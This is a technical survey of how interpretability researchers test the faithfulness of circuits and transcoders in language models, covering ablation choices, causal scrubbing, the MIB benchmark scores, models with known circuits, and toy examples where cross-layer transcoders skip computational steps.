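Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing random edges from outside it. But for IOI and Greater-Than, patching the whole model with altered-prompt activations did less damage than patching only the circuit. This didn't happen when the researchers replaced activations with zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, especially when the replacement activations come from altered prompts.

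Testing a circuit on held-out prompts checks whether it fits only the sample used to find it. Passing is stronger evidence when the new prompts differ more from that sample. A circuit that passes on the same templates with different names may still fail on other versions of the task, as Rai and colleagues found for entity binding.

### Causal scrubbing

A list of heads and edges shows where information may flow, but not what information each component carries. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test claims about both. A hypothesis about a mechanism implies that certain activations are interchangeable, so the experimenter swaps them and checks whether the behaviour persists.

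In the induction circuit, for example, the hypothesis is that the first-layer head at B passes on only the identity of the preceding token, A. The experimenter replaces the head's activation with one from another text in which the token at that position also follows A but everything else differs. If the hypothesis is right, the second-layer head still attends to B and copies it. The experimenter also gives components that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant activations from random texts. Unlike ordinary resampling, which replaces activations only outside the circuit, causal scrubbing also replaces activations inside it.

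One way to score the result is the percentage of loss recovered, where loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the intact model, 4.0 when the activations are fully randomised, and 2.5 after the swaps. The hypothesis then recovers (4.0 − 2.5) / (4.0 − 2.0) = 75% of the loss. Redwood Research used the method to refine an account of induction in a small language model and to study how another model checks whether parentheses balance.

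A vague hypothesis passes more easily because it permits fewer swaps. One that treats every detail of the input as relevant permits no swaps, so it recovers 100% without explaining anything. A precise hypothesis can also pass when it claims too much. Suppose it says that the first-layer head passes on the preceding token, when the head actually passes on only that token's first letter. Swaps that keep the whole token also keep its first letter, so the hypothesis would still pass. And because the score is an average, harmful swaps on some texts can cancel out helpful ones on others.

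The full procedure also often requires too much computation to be practical for larger models, because it treats every path from input to output separately and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Most studies therefore ablate nodes or edges instead.

### One circuit, many scores

Even a simple faithfulness test involves many choices. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six: the size of the components, whether to ablate nodes, edges or paths, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy or restore information, and whether to do so inside or outside the circuit. The paper compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made the same choices.

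They then rescored the IOI circuit, which had originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. When they ablated edges at the token positions specified by the circuit, the median score was well over 100%. This worried them because that version best matches the original hypothesis. Replacing mean activations with activations from other prompts lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%.

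The score also depends on whether we average the logit differences before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit.

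Scores varied widely between prompts even with the same method, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

They conclude more broadly that the ablation partly defines the task, so scores under zero ablation and mean ablation are both valid but measure different things. With zero ablation, the IOI circuit must include the components that make the model predict a name at all. With mean ablation over similar sentences, the information that a name comes next stays in place, and the circuit only has to determine which name.

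### MIB: two scores for a series of circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, was one attempt to resolve these inconsistencies by standardizing how circuits are tested. Its circuit-finding track covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and tasks including IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It tests every circuit with the same altered prompts. A private test set prevents tuning to the answers, and its IOI sentences use names and objects that don't occur in the public data.

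Participants submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. MIB plots faithfulness against size and summarises the curve in two ways:

CPR = area under the faithfulness curve

CMD = area between the faithfulness curve and 1

CPR stands for integrated circuit performance ratio, and higher is better. CMD stands for integrated circuit–model distance, and 0 is best. The two disagree about circuits that outperform the model, as these invented results show:

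| Faithfulness of the circuits | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 at every size | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 at every size | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.2 at every size | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 over half the range, 1.2 over the rest | 1.0 | 0.2 |

A circuit that scores 1.2 raises CPR above the value for a perfect copy of the model, but it adds as much to CMD as a circuit that scores 0.8. CPR is therefore suitable for finding components that help with a task, while CMD is better for explaining everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes.

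*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on MIB with eight new methods for finding circuits. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, since the best method depended on the measure. A hybrid that averages the edge scores from three versions of EAP and from Edge Pruning was strongest on CPR, while a method that filters out edges whose scores change sign between samples did especially well on CMD. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the hybrid had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03, and the filtering method had 1.89 and 0.02. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), however, reported that the hybrid led the leaderboard on both measures.

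The two figures in each pair can't come from the same circuits. CMD is always at least as large as the distance between CPR and 1, so circuits with a CPR of 2.43 must have a CMD of at least 1.43. The entries presumably select edges differently for each measure. Keeping only edges that favour the right answer raises CPR, while ranking edges by absolute score also keeps edges that oppose it, which brings the circuit's behaviour closer to the model's.

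In September 2026, MAttr led the official leaderboard with an average CPR (the main measure) of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its circuits therefore typically favoured the right answer several times as strongly as the full model did. By the same inequality, their average CMD must be at least 4.6. MAttr is very good at finding components that promote the right answer, but its circuits do not closely reproduce the model's behaviour.

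On CMD, by contrast, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found averages of about 0.92 for MAttr's published node circuits and 0.24 for JuntaLearner's, across twelve combinations of model and task in MIB's public test data. Earlier in the year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, which changes how gradients pass through a network's non-linear steps. Compared with the methods in the original MIB paper, RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks on Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two.

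Both measures also give little weight to small circuits. The submitted sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but MIB computes the area on a linear one. Circuits with up to 2% of the model's edges therefore cover only about 2% of the range, even though many researchers look for circuits that small. Arora and colleagues point out that a random ordering gets a CPR of about 0.25 because its faithfulness rises from near 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it.

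One proposed measure, compactness, counts how often the circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one, and gives more weight to small circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a similar weighting for faithfulness, which they cap at 1. In one of their examples, one method's circuits worked even at the smallest sizes, while a second method's circuits did nothing until they contained about 1% of the components, and then their faithfulness rose above 1. CPR scored the second method higher, at 1.01 to 0.94, and CMD also ranked it higher, by a small margin. The capped, weighted measure scored the first method higher, at 0.76 to 0.59.

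### Models with a known circuit

Faithfulness would matter less if researchers could compare a circuit with the correct one. Nobody knows the correct circuit for an ordinary language model, so some researchers build models whose circuit is known. Tracr, for example, compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One such program computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and another reverses a sequence.

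Even here, the correct circuit depends on the ablation. In the "x" program, one edge from the input to an attention head carries only the positions of the characters. Positions are the same in every prompt, so swapping in activations from another prompt leaves them intact, and the edge can be left out of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the circuit must then include the edge.

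This partly explains ACDC's poor results on compiled models when it used altered prompts. The reference circuit contained the edges necessary under zero ablation, but ACDC was searching for those necessary under resampling. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference to match the search, ACDC and two other methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

A compiler sets the weights of a Tracr model directly, so they may look nothing like the weights that training produces. *InterpBench* (2024) instead provides 85 transformers trained with gradient descent to follow the circuits of compiled models. The training procedure swaps a component's activation between two inputs and adjusts the weights until the output changes as it would in the compiled model. It also adjusts the weights so that swapping the activations of components outside the circuit has no effect. One further model, with six layers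 of four heads each, follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

Methods recover these circuits well but not perfectly. In tests by Yin and colleagues, EAP-IG and CircuitLasso each got about three edges wrong per circuit. On MIB's InterpBench measure, a random ranking scores 0.44, while versions of EAP and EAP-IG score between 0.71 and 0.81.

Edge counts can also mislead. The listed circuit for one InterpBench model has 30 edges, but *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* had to expand it to 587 edges to reproduce its original behaviour in a program that ablates edges. The original program keeps or ablates whole components, so each component in the circuit can send its output anywhere.

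InterpBench models are closer to natural models than compiled ones are, but they are tiny, each was built around one circuit, and their training discourages the backup components found in GPT-2. A method that fails on them has a clear problem, but success doesn't guarantee that it will work on a model whose mechanisms overlap.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Even if faithfulness scores depend on the ablation, they might still rank circuits correctly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, published in October 2026, tested this with pairs of equal-sized circuits. It used ten InterpBench models and four tasks with published circuits: IOI, Greater-Than, docstring completion and acronyms.

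The researchers measured each circuit's faithfulness score, which is its KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts, so lower is better. As a reference measure, they used how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, or, for Greater-Than, how often it gives a valid year. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score does worse on the reference measure. For example, suppose circuit A matches the model's answer on 95% of prompts and has a divergence of 0.30, while circuit B matches on 90% and has a divergence of 0.25. The faithfulness score ranks B above A, even though B's match rate is five percentage points lower.

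In the first experiment, the researchers altered each known circuit without using a discovery algorithm, swapping anywhere from one component to 75% of them for others and keeping the size the same. When they replaced the activations outside the circuit with ones from other prompts, the score misranked 4.4–7.8% of pairs on the four published tasks and 0.7–16.3% on the InterpBench models. On Greater-Than, using zeros instead raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, slightly worse than chance. The misranked choices there lost an average of 25.5 points.

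Zero ablation wasn't always the worst choice. When the researchers compared the published IOI circuit with altered versions of it, the score misranked 33.9% of pairs under mean ablation but 3.9% under zero ablation.

They then compared circuits from the same discovery method. Edge-SP, the fourth method in the table, uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. The table gives the share of misranked pairs for the four published tasks, with the average loss in percentage points in brackets.

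| Method | Activations from other prompts | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

Changing the metric didn't help. With activations from other prompts, the overall rate was 18.0% for the KL divergence, 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for the probability difference. On the InterpBench models, the rate for the KL divergence was 8.7%. A score that looks reliable on models with known circuits may therefore be less reliable on natural ones.

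The misranking rates of 13.2–24.4% look more serious than the resulting losses. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is a single prompt, so many of these pairs are close to ties that sampling noise could reverse. The two measures can also legitimately disagree, since a small shift in probability may change the top answer while a larger one leaves it unchanged. In the first experiment, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings on published tasks led to a loss of at least five percentage points when the replacements came from other prompts, compared with 10,607 of 16,234 when the replacements were zeros.

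The paper attributes the misrankings to context distortion. Ablation replaces the signals that components inside a circuit normally receive from outside it. A circuit may score well because it works well with the replacements, not because it captures what the model normally does.

To test this explanation, the researchers selected 100 pairs of circuits that the score misranked on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections. For each pair, they tried up to 50 sets of connections on the validation prompts and checked the successful ones on the other prompts. For 96 pairs, at least one restoration corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

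These reversals show that the ablated context can determine which circuit ranks higher. They are weaker evidence that restoration corrects errors in general, because the researchers searched for restorations that would reverse the ranking, and a similar search might also reverse correct rankings. The restored signals can also supply information that the circuit doesn't compute, so the paper treats restoration as a diagnostic rather than a better score.

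The yardstick has a similar weakness, because it too measures the circuit in an ablated model, always with activations from other prompts. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that the ranking of circuits depends on whether ablation uses zeros or activations from other prompts. The zero-ablation score is wrong only if the other ranking is right. The paper acknowledges that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its mechanism. On docstring completion, the published circuit, which people traced by hand, matched the model on 34% of prompts, while Edge-SP's circuits averaged 37%. That slight advantage doesn't show which is closer to the model's own computation.

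## Can a replacement model reach the right output by a different route?

The error terms in an attribution graph make the local replacement model match the original model on the graph's prompt, even if the two models compute the output differently. In the same way, 2x and x² both equal 4 when x is 2, but they equal 6 and 9 when x is 3. To test whether two models compute an output the same way, researchers have to change something and check whether both models respond alike.

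### Perturbing both models

*Circuit Tracing* first tested whether strong connections in a graph correspond to strong effects in the original model. For 20 prompts, it ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between the graph's influence scores and these changes was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The correlation ignores the direction of the effects, because influence scores use absolute values and the researchers took absolute values of the measured changes to match. If the graph showed one feature activating another that it actually suppressed, this would still count as agreement. Some of the agreement may also be automatic, as in the interventions on Haiku, because each ablation fixed the MLP outputs in three layers.

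In a broader test, researchers applied the same perturbation to the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the changes in later layers. One layer after the perturbation, the two models' changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared difference between them was about 0.4 of the original change's squared length. For example, two numbers in the original's residual stream might change by (5, 0) while the corresponding numbers in the replacement change by (4, 3). The cosine similarity is then 20/25 = 0.8, and the squared difference is 1 + 9 = 10, which is 0.4 of the original change's squared length of 25.

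The discrepancies compounded over later layers. The direction of the change drifted gradually, while its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect the normalisation step, which rescales the stream in the original model but uses fixed denominators in the replacement. Per-layer transcoders had similar directional errors. The test kept attention patterns fixed in both the original model and the replacement, so it missed any effect of a perturbation on where the heads attend.

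A graph is therefore more reliable for predicting the next step than for predicting an effect many layers later. The successful interventions in published case studies don't contradict this, because they test the graph much more coarsely than predicting how one feature affects another would. They usually change a whole group of features and use the range of layers that gives the largest effect.

Testing features individually is also difficult because ablating a single feature may have no effect. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that this was the usual result in CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, where on average only about 185 and 255 features, respectively, had any effect. Other features may have compensated, so a null result neither confirms nor refutes the graph.

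Interventions still provide evidence that a match between outputs can't. In the Texas–California swap, the features came from the transcoder, but the answer came from the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this makes the check partly independent of the transcoder, because a wrong account would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

### A transcoder that memorises

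Toy models make it possible to see a transcoder take a different route, because their true computation is known. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in a list:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Only one of the two terms is active for any nonzero number. Most numbers in the training inputs were zero, and the rest were random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs learned nearly the same units as the original layer, with one unit for positive values of each number and one for negative values.

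Olah then mixed in many copies of one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra feature of the form

y += p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

For example, if λ = 1 and b = 2, the dot product p·x is 3 on the repeated input, so the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1 and its output is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which is correct. The feature is inactive on an input such as (0.9, 0, 0, …). The original layer needs three active units to handle p, whereas the transcoder needs one.

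The original layer processes p like any other input, so the new feature represents memorisation that doesn't occur in the layer. Such a feature forms only if the training data repeat an input and training penalises active features. How strongly the transcoder memorised p depended on the frequency of p multiplied by the strength of the penalty. In Olah's example, p made up 5% of the data.

Language models memorise some texts, so a transcoder should have features for them. We can't tell from the activations alone whether the model has memorised a text or only the transcoder has.

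### A circuit with a missing step

A cross-layer transcoder can also leave out a step between layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows this with a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer's four neurons, e to h, detect differences within each pair, and the second layer's single neuron, i, checks whether both pairs contain a difference.

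| Neuron | Formula | a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1 | a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | ReLU(a − b − 1) | 1 | 1 |
| f | ReLU(b − a − 1) | 0 | 0 |
| g | ReLU(c − d − 1) | 0 | 0 |
| h | ReLU(d − c − 1) | 1 | 0 |
| i | ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1) | 1 | 0 |

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features in each layer. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four corresponded to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and the other four detected pairs with matching values.

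A single first-layer feature can recognise the input in the third column of the table:

ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

On that input it gives 4 − 3 = 1. Changing any of the four values lowers the sum to 2 or less, so the feature is zero on the other 15 inputs. One of its decoder vectors can write the correct values of e and h to the first layer's output, and another can write i = 1 to the second layer's output.

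A graph based on such features has a path from the inputs straight to i but none from e or h to i, although the real network uses those connections. If we set e to zero on this input, i becomes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 in the real network, but the lookup feature would still write 1. The researchers also trained per-layer transcoders on the same network, and these recovered the second step. A first-layer feature in a per-layer transcoder can't write to the second layer's output, so it has no such shortcut.

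The CLT for the XOR network had perfect reconstruction but lacked a step that the network performs, so close agreement on outputs is weak evidence about the features between input and output. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) relies on this kind of evidence. It reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time, and concludes that a poor decomposition can't explain why one kind of circuit was absent from the small model.

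### Why the shortcut costs so little

The sparsity penalty treats all of a CLT feature's decoder vectors as one long vector. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. Its combined vector has length √4 = 2, whereas the lengths of four separate features, one per layer, add up to 4. The tanh in the penalty increases the shared feature's advantage. If the other factors inside the tanh multiply to 1, the penalty is tanh(2) = 0.96 for the shared feature and 4 × tanh(1) = 3.05 for the four separate features. In a CLT that instead keeps a fixed number of features active, extra decoder vectors add no penalty.

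This pushes training towards representing later steps with features that are already active in an early layer. The XOR network shows that this collapse can happen, but not that it always gives the sparsest description. Across the 16 inputs, an average of 1.25 of the network's own neurons are active, compared with about two features in the CLT that the researchers analysed in detail.

One proposal is to add up the lengths of the decoder vectors instead of taking the length of the joined vector. In the example, this would raise the length from 2 to 4, but the penalty only from tanh(2) = 0.96 to tanh(4) = 1.00. This may explain why someone who tried the change on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. Applying tanh to the length of each decoder vector before adding would raise the penalty to 3.05 and remove the advantage. Another proposal is to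 let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would rule out long shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training.

### Signs of collapse in language models

For language models, the evidence is indirect. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with about 12–15 active features per layer on average. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout.

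They also built graphs for Gemma 2 2B from existing transcoders and added up the positive contributions of each layer's features to the most likely token. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the total came from the first two layers. With the per-layer transcoders, the total grew steadily with depth.

Both results fit the theory, but even a faithful CLT would favour early layers somewhat, because it merges repeated features into one early feature. The concentration in early layers becomes a problem when later layers compute something new. *Circuit Tracing* describes a possible case in the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement.

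The two kinds of transcoder disagree most clearly on the MIT licence, a short software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell", and another responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. This suggests that the model combines general grammar with a memorised correction. The CLT graph has features for "sell" and for the commas in this list, connected mainly to features in the first two layers, which suggests a memorised lookup.

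The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT to the verb-list features, although these features also work outside the licence. They were active at the expected position in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell". In a licence text the researchers invented, suppression also moved the prediction towards "-ing" forms.

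These interventions are good evidence that the features can affect verb forms in Gemma, including in text it hasn't memorised. They don't establish how much the features contribute to "sell" when the model runs without intervention. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right about this prompt and that the per-layer transcoders could have introduced an intermediate step the model doesn't use.

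### A check against a known mechanism

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares a CLT with an earlier, partial account of how GPT-2 small handles Greater-Than. In that account, neurons in the later MLP layers lower the logits of years before the start year and raise those of years after it. The CLT had 589,824 features, with an average of 79 active per token, and its replacement model had a token accuracy of 59%.

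The researchers built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and selected the features that contributed most to the ten most likely tokens. They then ran the prompt with about 100 different start years and calculated how much each feature directly promoted every possible end year.

Many of the features were relevant. The one that contributed most to "18" is typically active just before a text gives a later year, even one written in Roman numerals. But on the test prompts it strongly promoted end years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it favoured 62 even after 1790. Other features were active only for a few start years, one for 06 to 14 and another just for 11. A fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, which are often wrong.

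Some features had no clear counterpart in the earlier account. One promoted even end years after odd start years and was also active before the second of two opposites in phrases such as "pros and cons". Another promoted multiples of five.

The narrow features look like entries in a lookup table, as we would expect from the toy models. But the researchers chose features using only the 1711 prompt, which favoured features that respond to 11. Their calculation also counted only direct effects on the output and left out interactions between features. Because the earlier account was incomplete, a feature missing from it may still be real. The replication shows that a CLT can find relevant parts of a known mechanism without the original study's manual work, but it doesn't settle whether the CLT follows the same steps.

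### Does a missing step matter?

One objection readers raised to the XOR result was that a single layer can compute the same function, so it may not matter that the CLT uses only one. The researchers replied that a CLT is meant to show how the original network solves the task, rather than to achieve perfect reconstruction, and the original uses two steps.

Another reader thought the licence example might show only that this CLT had missed a feature. The researchers answered that the training penalty makes CLTs more likely to miss features of this kind. That is convincing as a general concern. However, a random omission and a systematic one would look the same in a single graph, so showing that the omission is systematic would take more cases, which the researchers said they were working on.

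A third objection was that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The reader who raised it suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1. The researchers agreed that this would be useful but replied that two circuits can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently.

The XOR network itself supports their reply. The activations of four lookup features like the one above, one for each input that makes the expression true, add up to exactly i for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. The sum differs from i only outside that range. With a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, for example, the original network gives i = 1 and the lookup table gives 0. A test on new inputs within the usual range would therefore miss the difference, but setting e to zero reveals it on an ordinary input. The lookup table is safe to use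 for predicting outputs in that range, but not for finding out what happens when a component is removed.

### Comparing Jacobians

Olah proposed a way to make a transcoder respond to changes as the original layer does. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of slopes that gives the rate at which each output changes with each input. On the repeated input p, the first three inputs and outputs of the absolute-value layer have this Jacobian, shown beside that of the memorising feature with λ = 1:

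| | Original: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Memorising feature: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both give (1, 1, 1) on p. If x₁ rises by 0.1, however, the original's output changes by (0.1, 0, 0) and the feature's by (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Jacobian matching adds a penalty for this difference to the training loss:

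‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries, which here is 6. Computing every entry is too expensive for a large layer, so Olah used an equivalent average over random vectors v:

E[ K · ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖² ]

If v has length 1 and K is the number of dimensions, the average equals the full sum. Backpropagation can compute the product of a Jacobian and a vector without building the full Jacobian. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature, but the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

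The same comparison would reveal the missing step in the XOR network. On the input worked through above, i rises by 1 for every unit added to e, f, g or h. In the CLT, the second layer's output doesn't depend on that layer's input, so the corresponding slopes are zero.

Olah acknowledged that matching Jacobians has limits. A transcoder can artificially match the Jacobian by learning features with large weights that are barely active, because these features change the Jacobian a lot but add little to some sparsity penalties. An exact match may also be undesirable if the model uses superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the Jacobian will contain one strong direction for that feature and nine weak ones that a sparse description should leave out. The Jacobian also describes only the effects of very small changes, so two layers with the same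 Jacobian on an input may still respond differently when an experimenter switches off a whole feature.

### Training transcoders to follow the model more closely

Measurements suggest that real transcoders have much room for improvement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) compared the Jacobians of an MLP in Gemma 3 4B and its transcoder and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3, compared with 0.58 for the memorising feature in the table above. Nearly all the agreement came from features that closely resemble single neurons, and the remaining features reached only about 0.05.

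They also examined open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it tended to resemble any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the model and layer. They took this as preliminary evidence that the connections across layers don't reflect the original computation. But resemblance to a neuron is an indirect measure, since a feature that combines computation from several layers might not resemble any one neuron even if it were accurate.

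In one change to training, they started each encoder vector near a neuron's direction instead of at random. In a transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the share of features whose encoder vector had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%. Training also reached the same loss sooner. Starting this way keeps the dictionary closer to the MLP's neurons, but it doesn't directly train the transcoder to respond to changes as the MLP does.

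Part of the Jacobian gap comes from the design of transcoders. Each active feature reads one direction and writes one direction, so a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replaced features with units that each apply a small matrix to the input:

f(x) = Σ φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) · UₜVₜx

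The vector eₜ and threshold bₜ determine when unit t is active, φ is the activation function, and the matrix UₜVₜ determines what the unit does to the input. A single unit can act on many directions, between 32 and 512 in the experiments. On the 18L model, this design matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active units. Transcoders also appeared to get less faithful as they grew. However, the new units have no fixed output direction, so a graph also needs SAE features to describe the inputs and outputs. The researchers couldn't clearly interpret the role of many units.

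Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, tried to keep each layer accurate by changing the training loss. They studied what reasoning training had changed in a model by running the original MLPs alongside small transcoders that supply only the difference. They trained the transcoders to match the reasoning model's final output and its state after every layer, and added a bridging loss. At each layer, this loss takes the state from the model with transcoders, runs it through the reasoning model's remaining layers, and penalises any difference in the final output. It also does the same with the two models swapped. The loss is high when a transcoder layer makes errors that only later transcoder layers can correct, because the reasoning model's own layers won't correct them.

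For the 7B model, the version with the most active features, about ten per token, disagreed with the reasoning model's top token 9.2% of the time, compared with 28.5% without the transcoders. Using the transcoders in only some layers always brought the outputs closer to the reasoning model's than using them in all layers. This suggests that the layers don't rely on each other to cancel errors. The researchers also traced words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, and suppressing these in the reasoning model itself made its answers shorter.

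Because each transcoder writes only to its own layer, it can't skip steps as a CLT can. But the method avoids much of the original problem by leaving the base model's MLPs in place, so it can show what training changed while most of the computation remains undecomposed. The bridging loss also checks states only between layers, so a transcoder could still get from one state to the next differently from the layer it imitates.

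We can check the steps within a layer only in a model where those steps are known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a transformer whose MLP output is, by design, the sum of a few vectors, one for each active neuron. Transcoders came closer to these vectors than SAEs did, with 52.6% higher average cosine similarity to the true vectors and 3.8 times lower reconstruction error. Learning from a layer's inputs as well as its outputs, as transcoders do, therefore seems to help, though we can't tell from this comparison how many of the true vectors a transcoder recovers.

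## Are the sparse features the model's own units?

Training an SAE or a transcoder always produces a list of features, and people can usually label many of them. Some of these features may be units the model computes with, while others may depend on the size of the dictionary, the strength of the sparsity penalty or the random initialization.

Low reconstruction error doesn't show that sparse features are the model's own units. For example, the activation (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but a single feature pointing along (1, 1) also reconstructs it perfectly. If the model sets the two coordinates for separate reasons, the two-feature description is right. But if the two often occur together, a penalty on active features will still favour the single feature.

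### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. *Circuit Tracing* used twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" to look for a general "say 'during'" feature, which would be active on all of them. It found only features that were active on some of the prompts, and these became less general as the transcoder grew.

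The narrow features may still be meaningful, since "during" occurs in many kinds of sentence. But the graphs for two prompts may then have different nodes for the same step, which makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism is general. Grouping related features into supernodes by hand helps, but is slow and probably loses information. Smaller transcoders may have broader features, but they capture less of the computation.

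In the related problem of feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one's role. For example, a feature for US cities may be inactive on "New York" and "Los Angeles". If the New York feature also writes the "US city" direction, one active feature can replace two, which lowers the sparsity penalty. An analyst who saw the inactive general feature might wrongly conclude that the model wasn't treating New York as a US city.

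### Circuits made of plain neurons

MLP neurons are part of the model, so they don't depend on a dictionary. Earlier comparisons, such as Marks and colleagues' on subject–verb agreement, suggested that neuron circuits must be far larger than feature circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with two changes.

The researchers first changed the unit of analysis. Earlier studies had treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as "neurons", but each entry adds up contributions from every neuron in the layer. The researchers instead used the activations of the neurons themselves, because the MLP's non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. This made circuits about 100 times smaller at similar faithfulness, though still somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

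Second, the researchers changed the scoring method from integrated gradients, which needed ten backward passes and gave noisy estimates, to RelP, which needs one pass. On the backward pass, RelP treats attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants, much as an attribution graph does. It also halves gradients where the MLP multiplies two signals. For example, if an activation is 2 × 3 = 6, multiplying each signal by its gradient gives 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, which add up to 12. Halving both gradients brings the total to 6, the actual activation.

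With both changes, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect scores on new sentences, and removing those neurons eliminated nearly all of the behaviour. According to the paper's abstract, controlling the behaviour takes about 100 neurons. Neuron circuits were also competitive with SAE circuits in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

These circuits contain only neurons, so the attention heads keep running and may do much of the computation. The connections are far less sparse than the nodes. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%. Some neurons are also hard to label. For example, one activates positively at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negatively on plural forms in other languages.

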